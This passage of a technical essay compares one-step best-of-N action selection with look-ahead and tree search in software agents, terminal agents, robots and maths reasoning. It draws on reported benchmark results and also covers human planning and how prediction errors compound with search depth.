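Look-ahead can reach 20 without these rounds of learning because it works out the later choices from a model instead of relying on a record of past ones. Its advantage depends on how bad the agent's habits are. If the agent already picked the right follow-up more than a quarter of the time, B would score above 5, and one-step selection would choose it too.

Real scores contain errors, so the agent will sometimes select an action that is worse than its usual behaviour. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows that the agent can still improve despite some of these mistakes. The new behaviour is at least as good as the old if Q(s, a) − V(s) averages zero or more over the situations the agent now meets and the actions it now selects. For example, a selector that gains 0.1 at each of nine steps and loses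 0.5 at the tenth has a net gain of 0.4.

### Agents that can't take a command back

Small improvements at each step matter in long tasks. If an agent makes the right decision 80% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a ten-step task 11% of the time. At 90%, it completes the task 35% of the time.

Tree search could also improve these decisions, but it has to return to an earlier state and try something else. A software agent often can't do that, as Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) explain in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*. The agent usually works in a container, an isolated computing environment. Tools for saving and restoring containers can lose shared memory or break background processes. Repeating all the earlier commands in a fresh container is slow and may lead to a different state.

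They therefore trained a critic on 80,000 recorded runs to estimate Q. At each turn, the agent writes four possible commands and runs the one the critic scores highest. They call this "1-step lookahead", though the agent simulates nothing. They compared it with making five complete runs and using the critic to pick one. The table shows the percentage of problems each method solved, out of 50 from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues.

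| Method | Fine-tuned Qwen model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary run | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Best of four commands at each turn | 32.4 | 29.2 |
| Best of five complete runs | 32.3 | 34.0 |
| Both | 40.0 | 40.0 |

Selecting among commands takes less compute than selecting among whole runs. Most of the compute in a long run goes to rereading its history, so writing four short commands per turn instead of one adds little, whereas five runs take five times as much. The benefit stopped growing at eight commands per turn. Selection also raised the critic's scores for runs that failed, an early sign of over-optimization.

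Bhandari and colleagues replaced the trained critic with an ordinary language model. At each turn, a *generator* model writes N candidate commands. A *selector* model reads the task, the history and the candidates, but not the generator's reasoning, and picks the command most likely to make progress. They tested two generators and two selectors on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent completes by typing commands, with four attempts at each task. The percentages below are averages over the two selectors.

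| Generator | Candidates per turn | Attempts that succeeded | Turns per attempt | Tokens written, relative to one candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon (375 billion parameters) | 1 | 73.3% | 70 | 1 |
| | 4 | 77.9% | 41 | 3.6–3.9 |
| | 8 | 76.7% | 34–37 | 5.6–6.3 |
| Qwen3.6 (35 billion parameters) | 1 | 47.5% | 65 | 1 |
| | 4 | 52.8% | 40 | 5.2–5.7 |
| | 8 | 55.2% | 34 | 8.2–8.7 |

Two candidates gave about the same results as one. Going from four to eight helped Qwen3.6 but not K2-Horizon.

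Attempts became shorter because the selectors tended to choose commands that edited or tested something over commands that only read files, and they rejected many commands that repeated an earlier failure. K2-Horizon improved mainly because it ran out of room for its history less often. It still submitted wrong answers in about a fifth of its attempts. With eight candidates, Qwen3.6 submitted wrong answers in 34.6% of attempts, down from 44.9%.

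Bhandari and colleagues also had a language model look for faults in attempts at 36 hard tasks. It found looping in 42% of Qwen3.6's ordinary attempts and 24% of those with eight candidates. Even among failed attempts, those with eight candidates had fewer faults, averaging 6.8 out of a possible 28, compared with 8.9 for ordinary attempts. However, the judge was a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which was also one of the selectors, so it may have favoured runs that matched its preferences.

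Both selectors were stronger than the generators. One of them, Kimi-K3, solves about 88% of these tasks by itself in public tests that used different agent software, which is more than either generator solved with Kimi-K3's help. If Kimi-K3 can be consulted at every turn, it might be better to let it write the commands.

Bhandari and colleagues didn't compare their method with selecting among complete runs, but a concurrent study, *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026), did. Its generator, a 9-billion-parameter model, succeeded in 50.0% of its attempts at a similar set of tasks. When the same model also chose from eight candidates at each turn, the success rate was 51.0%. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, made the choice, the rate was 68.0%. The generator was therefore already proposing useful commands that it couldn't recognize.

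Using a copy of the small model to select each command, after training it to imitate GPT-5.6 Sol's judgments on pairs of commands, raised success to 57.1%. Picking the best of five complete runs gave the same result at about three times the estimated cost. Combining the two methods, with the trained selector at each turn and a final choice among three runs, raised success to 66.3%. Picking the best of seven ordinary runs reached only 59.2% and cost more.

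A weak judge can also lower the success rate. A model with 4 billion parameters succeeded 38.8% of the time with one run, but 34.7% of the time when it did three runs and picked the one it judged best.

Kang and colleagues also examined where the trained selector still differed from GPT-5.6 Sol. In about two thirds of the cases that another model judged to be clear mistakes, the selector had wrongly predicted what a command would do or whether it would run at all. A selector still has to predict the consequences of its choices, even if it never simulates them.

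### Tree search before the robot starts

*Look Before You Leap* does the tree search in advance and gives the robot only the lessons from it:

1. In a simulator, which can restore earlier states, tree search explores the movements that the robot's policy proposes and records the total reward that followed each one.
2. A small model with 0.8 billion parameters learns to predict those totals from the robot's observations, the instruction and the proposed movement.
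3. On the real robot, the policy proposes several movements, and the small model scores them. It deducts points where its five internal estimates disagree.
4. The robot carries out the first part of the movement with the highest score, observes the result and repeats the process.

The robot uses best-of-N without search. But the scores come from runs in which tree search chose some of the later actions, so they reflect better choices than the policy would make on its own. In the opening example, such a scorer would give B a value between 2 and 20.

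One simulated navigation test measured the gains from one-step selection and look-ahead separately. A language model with 9 billion parameters succeeded 39.2% of the time with a single proposal and 43.3% when it took the most common of several. Choosing with a scorer trained only on what followed the model's usual behaviour raised the success rate to 50.8%, and using a scorer trained on tree search raised it to 56.1%. One-step selection therefore supplied about 70% of the total gain over a single proposal, and look-ahead supplied the rest.

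The scorer can rank a plan that the language model rarely proposes above one it proposes often. In one example, the instruction mentioned an apple on the sofa but asked the agent to find a plate and move it to a table. The language model proposed going to the sofa first in 44% of its samples and going for the plate in 6%. The scorer rated the plate plan higher, and the agent completed the task in four steps.

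On a real two-armed robot, success over five tasks rose from 42.8% to 55.6% in 250 trials of each method. The gain was larger when irrelevant objects cluttered the table (32.8% to 48.0%) than when they didn't (52.8% to 63.2%). The researchers had adapted the scorer using 500 real demonstrations, so the results didn't come from simulation alone.

### Tree search and independent samples in language models

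When a language model solves a maths problem, it can easily return to an earlier line and continue differently. It can also predict the effect of each step perfectly, because a step only adds text. If look-ahead needed only these two things, tree search should do well on maths problems.

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, found no such advantage. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 23 sets of maths problems, using a second model to score the steps in its solutions. Best-of-8 applied these scores to complete solutions, while the tree searches also used the scores or simulated completions to decide which partial solutions to extend.

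| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated, relative to best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 1 |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.6 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 11 |
| Always extending the most promising partial solution | 46.0% | 8 |

The small differences among the first three could easily be due to chance. Monte Carlo tree search did unusually badly on one set, scoring 31.7% against 74.0% for best-of-8. On the other 22 sets the averages are 73.0% and 72.6%, so it roughly matched best-of-8 while using eleven times as many tokens.

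The main weakness was the scores, which correlated with the correctness of the final answer at about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Tree search has to rely on these less accurate early scores, whereas best-of-N can wait to score complete solutions. A perfect scorer choosing from the same eight answers would have reached 79.8% accuracy.

Tree search does better when it gets reliable feedback during the search. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) tested it on programming contests, where an agent can run a draft program on sample tests. Each node in the tree is a complete program, and the search either writes a new program from scratch or revises an existing one using its test results. All methods made the same number of calls to the language model, up to 128 with GPT-4o and 512 with DeepSeek-V3.

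With GPT-4o, this adaptive search beat both independent sampling and ordinary tree search at most call budgets. With DeepSeek-V3, all the methods performed similarly at first, and the adaptive search did better only after 64 calls. Methods that make the same number of calls can still use different amounts of computation, because a request to revise a program includes the earlier drafts and their errors, which makes the prompt longer.

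Other results also suggest that the quality of the intermediate scores matters most. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that tree search was nearly four times as efficient as independent sampling in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which players combine four numbers to make 24. In this game, it is fairly easy to see whether the remaining numbers can still make 24. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), recommends tree search for complex reasoning only if the scorer is at least 90% accurate.

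More search can make results worse. On school maths problems, *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) found that the accuracy of an AlphaZero-style search levelled off and then fell as its token budget grew, while a version using Gumbel sampling and sequential halving kept improving. Comparisons at truly equal compute remain rare, and *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls for a standard way to report how much each method uses.

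Sampling one step and looking ahead overlap when a model reasons before acting. In its written reasoning, the model can consider B, list the follow-ups, find the one worth 20 and then choose B, and an outside program counts all of this as one sample. This look-ahead doesn't require the agent to save or restore anything, so it also works where tree search can't. But the model is only predicting the consequences, and the agent has to run a command to find out what it really does.

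In both studies of terminal agents, choosing among several commands helped even though the generators reasoned before each one. Whether the selector should reason too is less clear. Giving only a verdict, without reasoning first, improved the results of Kang and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter selectors but worsened those of the smaller and larger ones. The maths and programming comparisons used models from 2024, which reasoned much less before answering, so an external tree search may help current models less.

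### How far people look ahead

Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, review the evidence that people plan by searching a tree of possible actions. People plan several steps ahead in some laboratory tasks, experts search deeper than novices, and time pressure makes the search shallower. The review gives no single figure for how far people search.

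Mental simulation is slow. Brain recordings suggest a step-by-step process that takes about 800 milliseconds per imagined state, along with a faster one that takes 40 to 200 milliseconds. At the slower pace, a person could imagine only about 12 states in ten seconds. Ten options at each step make 100 possible two-step sequences, so people have to leave most of them out.

People reduce the effort of looking ahead partly by *pruning*, which means dropping a branch that looks unpromising. In one experiment, people moved through a network of states in which each move gained or lost points, and the best routes included large losses early on. People considered several branches, pruned some and split the task into smaller parts. Anyone who drops a branch at the first large loss will miss any bigger gain that follows.

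People also limit their planning. In a fast game where they traced a path through disks scrolling down a screen, they preferred looking less far ahead, or updating their plans less often, to calculating less precisely. According to a theory called *plan-until-habit*, people combine this section's two methods by simulating a few steps and then using a remembered value for whatever comes after. A person who simulates one step would consider B's follow-ups and find the 20, while a person relying entirely on habit would value B at 2.

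The best-developed model of human play covers a version of tic-tac-toe on a 4-by-9 board, where a player needs four in a row to win. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions. In the model, a player scores the possible moves by simple patterns, drops those with low scores, and looks further ahead along the most promising sequence of moves. The scores include random noise, and the player sometimes overlooks a pattern.

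This model partly fits the shortlist account because the player filters moves at every level of the tree, much as people in Phillips and colleagues' model evaluate only the few options that come to mind. But the randomness comes from lapses and noisy judgment, and the player then takes the move that looks best. This model therefore doesn't support the idea that people deliberately make their final choice at random.

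In chess, it is hard to tell how much skill comes from proposing good moves and how much from searching deeply. In 1946, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud and found no difference in search between stronger and weaker ones, though the stronger players remembered positions better. Some later studies found deeper search among experts. In others, time pressure or counting backwards hurt experts more than novices, which suggests that experts rely more on search. One proposal is that players progress from novice to expert through better search and from expert to grandmaster through better pattern recognition.

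People also seem to know when looking ahead is worthwhile. In 12.5 million online chess games, players spent more time on positions where a chess program's deeper search found a much better move than its shallow search did. This tendency was stronger among better players.

### Do errors build up with depth?

A common objection to look-ahead is that errors accumulate, because each predicted step starts from the previous prediction. If each step of a simulation is right 95% of the time, a 10-step prediction is entirely right only about 60% of the time, and a 20-step prediction about 36%. A planner that searches many branches also tends to choose one whose value it has overestimated, an error known as the winner's curse.

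How much this matters depends on the stakes. Suppose B's payoff of 20 lies several steps away, and a single wrong prediction means the agent gets nothing. B is still better than A if the chance that every prediction is right exceeds 25%. That allows up to 27 steps if each prediction is 95% reliable, but only six if each is 80% reliable.

Planners can limit the problem by looking a few steps ahead, adding an estimate for everything after that, and planning again after each action. Suppose each simulated step adds an error of 0.3, and the final estimate is off by 4, but counts for 20% less with each step it moves into the future. The total error at depth H is then at most

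0.3·H + 4 · 0.8^H.

This is 4 with no look-ahead, 2.8 at five steps and 3.4 at ten. A moderate look-ahead works best in this example, and the best depth would be greater with a better model.

Replanning corrects errors that the agent can observe and recover from, but it doesn't help an agent that gave up A for a payoff that never existed, or one whose model makes the same mistake every time. The same objection applies to one-step selection, since its scores are also predictions about the distant future. The critic's errors are harder to see because it makes the whole prediction at once. In the maths experiments, the consequences of each step were certain, but errors in the scores still cancelled the benefit of search.

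### When each method is the better choice

Look-ahead is most useful when payoffs are delayed and the agent's usual behaviour would fail to obtain them. One-step selection can also handle delays if that behaviour is good, or if the critic has learned from behaviour as good as the agent's own. Zainullina and colleagues found that their software agent solved more problems when its critic gave more weight to distant rewards. The agent then took more steps and was less likely to skip useful ones with no immediate reward, such as reproducing a bug or testing a fix.

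Looking ahead works better with an accurate model, but the agent also needs good estimates of the positions where its search stops. Chess programs have both, whereas a terminal agent cannot reliably simulate most commands or score half-finished work, so using a strong selector to choose among a few candidates is often more practical.

Time pressure favours one-step selection. The robot in *Look Before You Leap* can propose and score one movement in 0.12 seconds and 64 in 0.34 seconds. With ten options per step, examining every three-step plan means evaluating 1,000 sequences. An agent with time to prepare can search in advance, as that robot's designers did.

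Both methods are easier when steps are reversible. If the agent in the opening example could undo a follow-up and try another, it would find the 20 within ten attempts without any model. When steps are irreversible, the agent can't search by trial and error, so a good prediction matters much more. It has to judge B before taking it, which requires a simulator or a trustworthy scorer. Without either, it has little reason to expect the 20, and the safer choice is to take the 5 or do something it can undo.
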